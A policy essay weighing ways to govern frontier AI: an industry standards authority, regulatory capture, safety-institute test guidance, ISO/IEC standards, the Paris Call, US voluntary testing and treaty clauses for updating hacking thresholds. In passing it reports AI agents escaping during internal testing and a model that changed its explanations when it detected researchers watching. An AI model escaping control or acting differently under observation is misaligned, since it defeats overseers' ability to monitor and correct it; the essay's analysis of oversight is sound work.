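Avani Desai (2026), writing in *Schellman CEO* under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?", raises a related problem, a "giant loophole" in the Accord's provision for independent assessment. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if auditors had to be accredited, but she is right to ask. An auditor that a company chooses, pays and can replace has an obvious reason to please that company, and the dates announced in December don't change that.

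### Amodei's law and Altman's limits

On 30 November the leaders of two of the Authority's three founding companies published plans that point in different directions. Amodei asked for legislation. He repeated his view that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but argued that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe. His outline has five parts, which La Nación summarises:

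- Developers would have to assess risks before selling a model, and also before training it or using it inside the company.
- Government agencies or authorised third parties would test and audit models, with the power to block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement.
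- Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards had not kept pace.

The first part would apply during testing, the stage at which the agents escaped in July. Hassabis's review before release would come too late to prevent such an escape.

The legal waiting period is also four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The two rules aren't identical, and Anthropic describes its own as experimental. But one would expect such a gap from a company that can be somewhat cautious alone and would accept more caution if its rivals had to match it. Amodei writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

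Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, started from the same competitive problem and proposed shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that people should decide how capable superintelligence may become relative to themselves. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the post's two principles. The first would limit how far AI may surpass people, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

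The first threshold would require a developer to show that it can reliably monitor what a model is doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's own products might already fail a strict version, since the company found in one study that GPT-6 Astra changed its explanations when it detected researchers watching.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to decide when a threshold applies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure eight days earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each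 piece that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and still gives usable readings after models have mastered an exam, which makes it attractive for a limit that has to last. It is harder to use across companies, because developers divide text into pieces in different ways. They would need a common unit and a test text that no model had seen in training. More seriously, further training can make a model much better at using software tools without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a sharp rise in hacking skill, which is probably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too.

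The post acknowledges that anyone interpreting such standards will need "some degree of judgment". Amodei is clearer about who should exercise that judgment. He would give a public authority the power to say no. OpenAI has also supported national and international standards, so it isn't opposed to government involvement. But if the shared limits stayed voluntary, the developer that most wanted to cross a threshold would decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

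Legislation wouldn't automatically solve this. thezvi supports independent audits of developers' risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. A legal duty to publish a document can have little effect beyond the document's publication.

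### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. When Anthropic proposed a federal framework in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

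Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and has no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported spares smaller companies. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists regulatory capture among the accusations Anthropic faces when it argues for regulation.

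The revenue threshold protects a ten-person start-up, but it does less to help a mid-sized rival that has just crossed it and has a tenth of Anthropic's legal staff. It also doesn't address rules that favour one business model over another. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can manage a duty to monitor how customers use it, but this is close to impossible for a company that has published the model's weights.

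Anthropic has something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is calling for a slower race while winning it, and is preparing to go public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. But we can't infer what the rules contain from the company's motive, and some of its requests are odd for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also says that complying with it shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal rule and immunity for anyone who follows it.

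Anthropic's June framework, though written by a developer, is also meant to limit developers' influence over their own auditors. Each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, presumably other than the evaluation fee. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The framework offers more protection against this influence than the White House Accord does.

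The industry body has attracted the same suspicion. The Straits Times reports that two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, published a post accusing the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. An exemption for start-ups, like the one in Hassabis's July plan, would save small companies money but wouldn't give them a say in the standards.

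The Authority, as reported, seems more vulnerable to capture than a law that developers help to draft. Its three founders would choose the chief executive, set the tests and decide which auditors qualify, and no public body would have to approve these decisions. The easiest standard for them to agree on is one that all three already meet. A statute that favours a developer has to survive scrutiny by legislators, rival companies and the public, and then by the courts. Legislators with few technical staff may still rely on developers for thresholds and test methods, so the risk of capture in a statute is greatest in its technical details.

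A captured law would do more damage, though. Cohere can ignore a voluntary body's bad standard as long as its customers ignore it too, but it would have to obey a bad statute, which would be slow to repeal. The two risks would combine if Congress took standards that the Authority had written for its members and made them compulsory for everyone. Hassabis's plan anticipated such a step, with Washington involved from the start. The SEC has to publish and approve most of FINRA's rules before they bind anyone, but the Authority's founders have no equivalent overseer, since the executive order stalled.

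## The case for informal standards among governments and technical bodies

Officials and engineers can agree on how to test a model without parliamentary ratification. They also don't have to decide who would punish a developer whose model failed, so governments that would never sign a treaty together can still compare methods. Each government stays free to legislate. Britain and Japan could get the same score from the same hacking test on the same model, and one could block the release while the other only published the result.

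Some governments value the freedom to differ. After an online meeting on AI security in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Some developers also want common tests. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman asked G7 leaders in June for an international forum to set accepted testing standards, and told them not to leave safety to technology companies.

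Developers' best claim to write the standards is that they know their own systems. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government safety institutes also have technical expertise. The institutes work with each other across borders, can bring a country's developers together, and, as part of government, have some credibility that a company lacks.

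### How the safety institutes agree on a test

The institutes' main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Dropping "safety" from the name may also have made cooperation easier, since governments can agree on how to measure hacking skill even if they disagree about how much of it is dangerous.

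The members held their first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Running the same tests at different institutes helps show when a difference in scores comes from the testing method rather than the model.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. An evaluator who used it to test whether a model could assist cyberattacks would work roughly like this:

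1. Decide what the test is for, such as judging whether criminals could misuse the model.
2. Define the ability to measure, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar code, and state what the test leaves out.
3. Look through existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for one that measures this ability. It shouldn't be so easy that all the leading models score near the top, and the model shouldn't have seen the questions in training.
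4. Write a protocol that covers the questions, prompts, settings and scoring.
5. Experiment to draw out the model's full ability, for example by changing prompts that make it refuse, and record each change.
6. Write the code, run the test, track the results and fix any faults. If software marks the answers, compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

Varying prompts between models makes scores harder to compare. NAAIMES wants evaluators to score every model the same way but allows different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. That's sensible when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's skill, but two institutes could both follow the guidance and report different scores because one of them found better prompts.

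The guidance drew heavily on an American draft. The US testing centre hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, wrote that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft guide to benchmark testing. Members then wrote posts on the questions they hadn't settled. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists Singapore's on testing whole products, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose and France's on what to test first when resources are short. The guidance was ready when the network met in Seoul in July.

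Seven months is quick for ten members. One of them helped by arriving with a draft, which also gave that member more influence over the result. NIST was open about this and said the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

The network also made its job easier by leaving out the hardest parts. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score is too high. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, though the systems that escaped in July were agents. AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

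### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in which each national delegation has an equal vote. A standard passes through four main stages:

1. **Proposal.** A member proposes a new standard. The national bodies vote on whether to start, and enough of them have to offer experts to do the work.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write a draft in a working group, and then revise it as the national bodies send comments.
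3. **National ballots.** The national bodies vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A second ballot may follow if the text has changed.
4. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard and usually charge for copies.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the committee responds to market need, as shown by proposals that its members approve. It therefore can't begin with whatever seems most dangerous. A standard for detecting whether a model behaves differently under observation would need a national body to ask for it and others to agree that it was worth their experts' time.

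By 2024 the committee had published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. A frontier developer can use all of these and also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. But the committee had focused mostly on AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a well-managed company could meet the standard and still release a model with dangerous hacking capabilities.

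The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wants the institutes to take their test methods to ISO and IEC. This would give the committee methods from people who test frontier models and give countries outside NAAIMES a vote on them, but the committee works slowly. ISO, IEC and ITU have also promised to work together on AI, but the commitments in ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) include attention to human rights and the social side of technology, which is different from developing a test for cyberattacks.

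The EU has brought technical standards closer to law by asking its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write some in support of the AI Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results hold outside the test. The NAAIMES guidance covers some of the same topics. Engineers can therefore start developing a method before legislators have decided whether to require it.

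### From the Hiroshima code to the Paris Call

Governments have also written codes that set out actions for developers without specifying a test. The G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. Its eleven actions for developers of advanced AI include testing systems before release, sharing information about incidents and investing in security. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies' practices easier to compare, but readers still have to rely on what each company reports about itself.

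French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Security on 9 November 2026. It calls for more outside checking. Governments and companies signed it together, which they couldn't have done with a treaty. The table is based on the summary in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

| Who commits | Commitment | A question for whoever applies it |
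|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail is enough? |
| Developers | Help qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems | Who qualifies, and what may they see? |
| Developers | Set up ways to interrupt a system's operation | How would this work once the weights are public? |
| Governments | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | Which country's courts would decide? |
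| Governments, developers and researchers | Create a common framework for evaluating and managing risk | What result should stop a release? |
| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and a shared public repository | Who decides what is sensitive? |
| All signatories | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents | How soon must a developer report? |

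More countries took part in Macron's meeting than signed. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the states that signed that day, along with companies and civil society groups. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but their countries weren't among the six. No EU officials were on the list of participants, although the EU has the most developed AI law of anyone involved.

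Two weeks later Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, dpa-AFX reported. Tripling the number of governments in two weeks would be remarkably fast for a treaty. Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles before they get access to markets. That requirement would make the Call much less voluntary for companies that want to sell in France.

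### Voluntary tests in the United States and Britain

A government institute can also arrange directly with a developer to test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic made such agreements with the US centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Under the 2024 agreements, NIST could receive major new models before and after their public release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

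Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They needed no treaty or new law to do this because Anthropic was willing to provide the model.

President Trump added a federal process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

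1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
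4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days and that the final order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service adds that the process could miss risks if large developers stayed out, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short.

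The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the American models that make its work so useful, and NAAIMES members would have much less to test together.

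The framework also leaves out models with public weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who thinks the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

Adam Conner, who wrote that October article, also doubts that the process is voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he cites what happened after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". In July the administration approved a general release.

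The Center is an advocacy group that is strongly critical of Trump, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But any developer that had seen Anthropic's customers lose access would think carefully before refusing a request. Companies may treat the order almost as a licence even though it is formally voluntary, and they would be working to a threshold that the public can't see.

A government can keep test questions secret and still disclose other parts of the test. The US centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with the company Scale AI on a benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Their typical accuracy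 was around 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Models also tended to answer even when they had recognised the possible harm. Scale withheld the questions so that developers couldn't train on them, but published enough to show what the test measures.

### Closed groups, vague texts and borrowed access

Informal agreements are easier to reach partly because some countries don't take part. Neither China nor India belongs to NAAIMES, and Kenya is its only African member. This weakens the claim that informal standards bring in rival states. ISO and IEC do better at including rivals, since American and Chinese delegations both vote in their AI committee.

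*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* proposes dividing the work between groups. A small group of like-minded governments would set safety thresholds, which need quick revision. The United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents, where they have a common interest, and the wider ISO and IEC membership could develop shared methods for understanding how models work. This seems practical, but it gives the most contested decisions to the group that the paper rates lowest for legitimacy. Countries outside that group could read and copy the thresholds but would have had no part in choosing them.

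Informal agreements can also be too vague to follow or break. Libnanews notes that the French announcement of the Paris Call included no timetable or sanctions. One defence of this vagueness is that nobody knows enough yet to be precise. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to learn much about how a model behaves outside the settings where evaluators test it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a product and then to several agents working together.

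That's a good reason not to write a numerical limit on loss of control into a text that nobody will want to reopen. But it doesn't justify every gap, because governments could set a deadline for reporting a serious incident without any advance in the science of testing.

The Paris signatories have partly addressed the problem by planning to use NAAIMES's work for the details. They want evaluations to focus especially on malicious use and loss of control. The network's guidance would help with some tests of malicious use, such as whether a model knows how to attack a computer system. Loss of control depends on how models tend to behave and what agents do with their tools. The network hasn't yet written guidance on either, so its work is much less help there.

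Institutes also depend on developers for access. A developer can't fire a government institute as it could a commercial auditor, but it can hand over a model late or withhold internal records. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. A government institute should meet the financial conditions easily. The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose what access they had, which would help institutes more because readers could see when a developer had given an institute less access than it gave others.

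Governments could legally require developers to give access to their models, and OpenAI itself has asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the US centre. Such a law would make the US centre much less dependent on developers. It would not help Kenya's institute, which would still need the goodwill of a developer or the US government to see a model before release.

An institute can also depend too much on its own government. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to two of the president's advisers. Critics told AP that the White House might soften findings to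 please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. If CAISSI doesn't publish its results, other institutes can't compare them with their own, even when they have all followed the same guidance.

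## The case for a treaty that leaves the detail to a technical body

A safety institute can design a good test but can't make developers take it. A treaty could make testing mandatory, but if it also specified the test, governments would have to renegotiate the treaty whenever models became too capable for that test. Supporters of a combined arrangement would limit the treaty to a short list of duties and a procedure for updating the technical details. A technical body would write the thresholds and test methods and revise them as capabilities changed.

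Under the cyberattack rule, states would agree to require independent testing of dangerous models, and the technical body would decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as dangerous. Governments would be agreeing to thresholds they hadn't yet seen. How much that should worry them depends on who sets the thresholds and whether a state can refuse them.

### Framework conventions

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, contrasts framework conventions with a piecemeal approach, in which states regulate one part of a problem as it stands during the negotiations and create no mechanism for later agreements. A framework convention sets out broad commitments and leaves the detail to later protocols. These commitments, such as a duty to develop policies on a subject, bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force, even if they are vague.

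Under a pure framework convention, diplomats still write the rules. Each protocol is a new agreement that states negotiate and join separately, and normally only parties to the convention may join. Experts can write rules only if the convention or a protocol gives them that power, for example by letting them amend an annex. Without such a clause, a framework convention could be as slow to update as any other treaty.

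Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid convention, with a wide scope but specific obligations and ways of implementing them on issues where states already converge. Those issues are hard to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but diverge on almost everything else, including which models their rules cover. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a numerical criterion.

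So states might agree fairly quickly on a duty to test and then get stuck on the threshold, which is a decent argument for delegating the threshold. But the technical body would then begin with the most disputed part of the rule and have few national laws to guide it. A study of middle powers also can't show whether the United States and China would agree even on the duty.

The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, but Villalobos and Maas think it leaves large gaps. It makes exceptions for national security, national defence and what developers do before deployment, which is when the agents that reached Hugging Face in July escaped. Further states can also join only if all the existing parties agree. Villalobos and Maas point to the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India declined to sign partly because it had not helped to negotiate it. They want an AI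 convention that aims for worldwide membership from the start.

They also describe the duties in a framework convention as ones that each party owes regardless of what the others do, without discussing the problem this raises for the AI race. Such duties suit a subject like human rights, where one government's abuses don't excuse another's. But a government that fears a rival will cheat wants to be able to stop complying if the rival does. A convention that restrained frontier developers would probably need inspections, a right for parties to suspend their duties, or both.

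Singapore has suggested a convention of this kind but has not settled its design. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. President Erdogan of Turkey also asked for a common legal framework in his UN speech.

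Balakrishnan's two models for a new institution, the ITU and the IAEA, do different jobs. An AI version of the ITU would write the hacking test, and an AI version of the IAEA would check whether states and developers were applying it. Keeping these jobs separate makes sense because an inspectorate that had written the test might be slow to report that it didn't work.

Balakrishnan's list of risks includes loss of control and the use of AI to build weapons, for which experts could write thresholds. It also includes economic, social and political upheaval, for which they probably couldn't. A hybrid convention could cover both kinds of risk, with detailed annexes for some and a general commitment on the rest. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he acknowledged that countries don't trust one another and suggested that they begin with comparable test methods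 and quick reporting of serious incidents across borders, both of which they could do without a convention.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, a multi-party network of legislators, has endorsed the proposal. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration by 23 November. The signatories ask the General Assembly for a resolution to start negotiations. They argue that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into public services and infrastructure but have no say over how developers build or release it. The signatures don't commit any government, though some signatories might vote on ratification.

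### Certified countries and systemic models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments rather than companies. The organisation would certify countries whose systems for overseeing AI meet international standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

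National legislatures would still write the rules for companies under this plan, and the organisation would assess their work. The plan resembles Belfield's proposal to keep advanced chips from states without certified regulators, but it also restricts imports from those states. Both measures would work better on small countries than on the United States or China. The import rule also gets harder to apply as AI spreads. If nearly every factory uses some AI in design or logistics, customs officers would have to trace which model was used to make a shipment of furniture.

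Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, would bind states to much less. His paper for ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, divides AI governance into three layers:

- A narrow binding core would deal with frontier systems that escape human control and with people who use advanced AI for biological, cyber or military attacks.
- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover shared test methods, common formats for incident reports, and recognition of other countries' assessments.
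- States would keep full discretion over everything else, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, requiring extra capital, closer supervision and a plan for winding them up. States kept control over the rest of banking. The authorities identify these banks using both measurements, such as size, and judgement, and he would identify frontier models similarly. His core would apply to models trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that had also shown capability "well beyond the prior state of the art".

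This compute threshold is ten to a hundred times as high as the EU's, so it would not apply to most developers. But better algorithms would weaken it, as they would MIRI's ban. In a little over two years, a training run at the EU's threshold could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today, and the core would not cover it. The capability condition, read literally, also leaves a gap, because it covers the first model to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill but not a second model that only equals it. The looser phrase in Stauffacher's recommendations, "demonstrated frontier capabilities", works better.

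He would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The ITU, the OECD and the network of safety institutes would write the voluntary standards, and he wants them to start now, without waiting for a treaty.

Stauffacher expects most countries to reject the treaty's core unless they also get access to the technology. He compares the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and he warns that many countries in the Global South think that promise was poorly kept. His offer would include shared regional computing and public funding for open models that countries can adapt. This offer is compatible with the core as long as the threshold stays well above the best open models. The two would conflict once an open model crossed the threshold, because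 anyone who had downloaded the weights could misuse them.

### One threshold under two clauses

Suppose fifty states join a treaty that requires each to have dangerous models on its territory independently tested before release. An annex defines a dangerous model as one that succeeds in at least 60 of 100 simulated cyberattacks. A year later, the technical body finds that criminals are getting real help from models that score about 45, and it lowers the threshold to 40. One state, which hosts a developer whose next model scores 50, objects.

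Under a ratification clause, the body's decision binds only the states that ratify it, so a state that objects doesn't have to do anything. The treaty may also require a minimum number of ratifications before the decision binds anyone. If that minimum is thirty, a government that ratifies in the first month may wait years for the others, though it can apply the lower threshold at home in the meantime.

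Under an opt-out clause, the new threshold takes effect on a fixed date, say six months after the body announces it, for every state that hasn't objected by then. To object, a state must send a notice before that date, and it then keeps the old threshold of 60.

| What a state does | Ratification clause | Opt-out clause |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the change | Bound at 40 after ratifying, once enough others have | Bound at 40 on the fixed date |
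| Nothing | Stays at 60 | Bound at 40 on the fixed date |
| Objects | Stays at 60 | Stays at 60 |

The clauses differ mainly in how they treat a state that doesn't respond. That difference matters a lot when most governments have no strong view and little parliamentary time, which is why some existing treaties on technical subjects use opt-outs. But the model that scores 50 falls outside the new duty under both clauses, because the only state with authority over its developer has refused. The other 49 states may all be bound by a threshold that none of their own models reaches.

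It would help if each party also had a duty to keep untested dangerous models off its own market. The developer would then need to pass a test to sell in the other 49 states, and might find it simplest to test the model before releasing it anywhere. Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions work the same way. But this duty would give a developer no reason to take more care during internal testing, so it wouldn't prevent another escape like the one in July.

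The treaty could abolish the opt-out and let a majority of members bind them all. The model would then need an independent test, if the state that hosts its developer had joined. That state would be less likely to join a treaty that let others rewrite its duties, and it could withdraw if it disliked the result. A milder version would let a state opt out for only two years at a time and require it to publish its reasons each time, including why a model that scores 50 needs no independent test.

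An opt-out clause can also loosen a rule. If the technical body raised the threshold to 80, the same procedure would bind every state that did not object to the new threshold. To guard against this, a treaty could use the opt-out clause for lowering the threshold and require a vote of all the parties to raise it.

### Experts and their employers

That possibility matters because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. A technical body might hire from those companies, borrow their staff or rely on their test results. Developers could then end up with power that governments thought they had given to neutral experts, and less publicly than through an industry body like the planned Standards Authority. Even Stauffacher notes that he prepared his paper with help from Claude, Anthropic's model, though this doesn't establish whether Claude influenced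 his proposals.

Parliamentarians have a broader objection. IPU (2026), the global organisation of national parliaments, reported from a side event at the UN's AI dialogue in July that AI governance "cannot be left to those with technical expertise". Parliamentarians for Global Action wants legislators to have a structured role in shaping and scrutinising any UN framework. An expert can estimate how many more intrusions would follow if models that score 50 went untested. But setting the threshold also means deciding whether a society should accept those intrusions in return for earlier access to the model, which is a political question.

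One reply is that states could describe the danger they want to prevent, such as a model that lets an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network, and experts could work out which test score corresponds to it. This is better than letting the experts decide everything, but they would still need a lot of judgement to link a score to that danger, because the safety institutes' guidance on automated testing left out how to interpret results.

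States could therefore also limit the body's judgement. The treaty could allow the body to move the threshold only between 30 and 70, bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from voting, and require published reasons for each change. An opt-out clause could give governments time to send each change to their parliaments before the deadline to object. These measures won't help much if the body learns about models only from the companies, so one of the few duties in the treaty itself should probably be to give the body's evaluators access to the models.

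### Frameworks that never acquire protocols

States that sign a framework convention can leave the difficult decisions to later protocols and then never write them. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective and that one on AI could be too. States signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. They took five years to add the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 UN climate convention, and the Council of Europe's 1995 framework convention on national minorities still has no protocol.

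For frontier AI, an empty framework convention could be worse than a delay. Governments could cite it as evidence that they had acted, and developers could argue that national laws should wait for the protocol.

On 25 November a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The draft dealt with development and the UN's own role, so a state that voted against it might still support a safety treaty. But fewer than half of the 183 states recorded supported a text about holding discussions, so agreement on a protocol with a hacking threshold seems unlikely soon.

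The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas propose partly addresses this problem. A convention that contains a few specific duties when states sign it can have some effect even if no protocol follows. States could also agree on a default, such as applying the testing duty to every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP until the technical body adopts a capability threshold. A developer that disliked this crude default would then have a reason to want the experts to finish. However, the first negotiation would be harder, because a government that would sign a statement of principles may hesitate to accept a specific number.

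### Bank rules without a treaty

Villalobos and Maas complain that proposals for AI institutions often rely on light analogies and neglect the design of the treaty. Stauffacher's comparison with banking is more detailed than most, but no treaty created the Basel Committee, which wrote the rules for the most important banks, or the Financial Stability Board, which worked with it. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors, and its standards have no legal force until its members put them into their own law. The precedent therefore supports his voluntary technical layer better than his binding core.

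The banking authorities managed without a treaty, but that doesn't show that AI can. The officials on the Basel Committee already had legal power over banks at home, so when they agreed that a large bank should hold more capital, they could require it. They also had a strong reason to do so, because the collapse of a large bank would have hurt their own economies badly.

Few of the officials who meet in the safety institutes' network have powers comparable to those of the bank supervisors on the Basel Committee. If they copied the Committee today, they could write an excellent standard and then have no way to apply it.

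A treaty could require each party to create a regulator that can demand tests and block a release, as banking already had national regulators with legal powers. Those regulators could then agree on thresholds, as bank supervisors do, and revise them without going back to diplomats. This would combine Stauffacher's narrow core with the national oversight that Trager and colleagues want to certify. Biometric Update notes that a convention would still have to settle whether one country's evaluation counts in another. Stauffacher leaves such recognition to voluntary cooperation, so a developer that had passed a test in Singapore might have to repeat it in Canada.

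## Who gets a seat under each route

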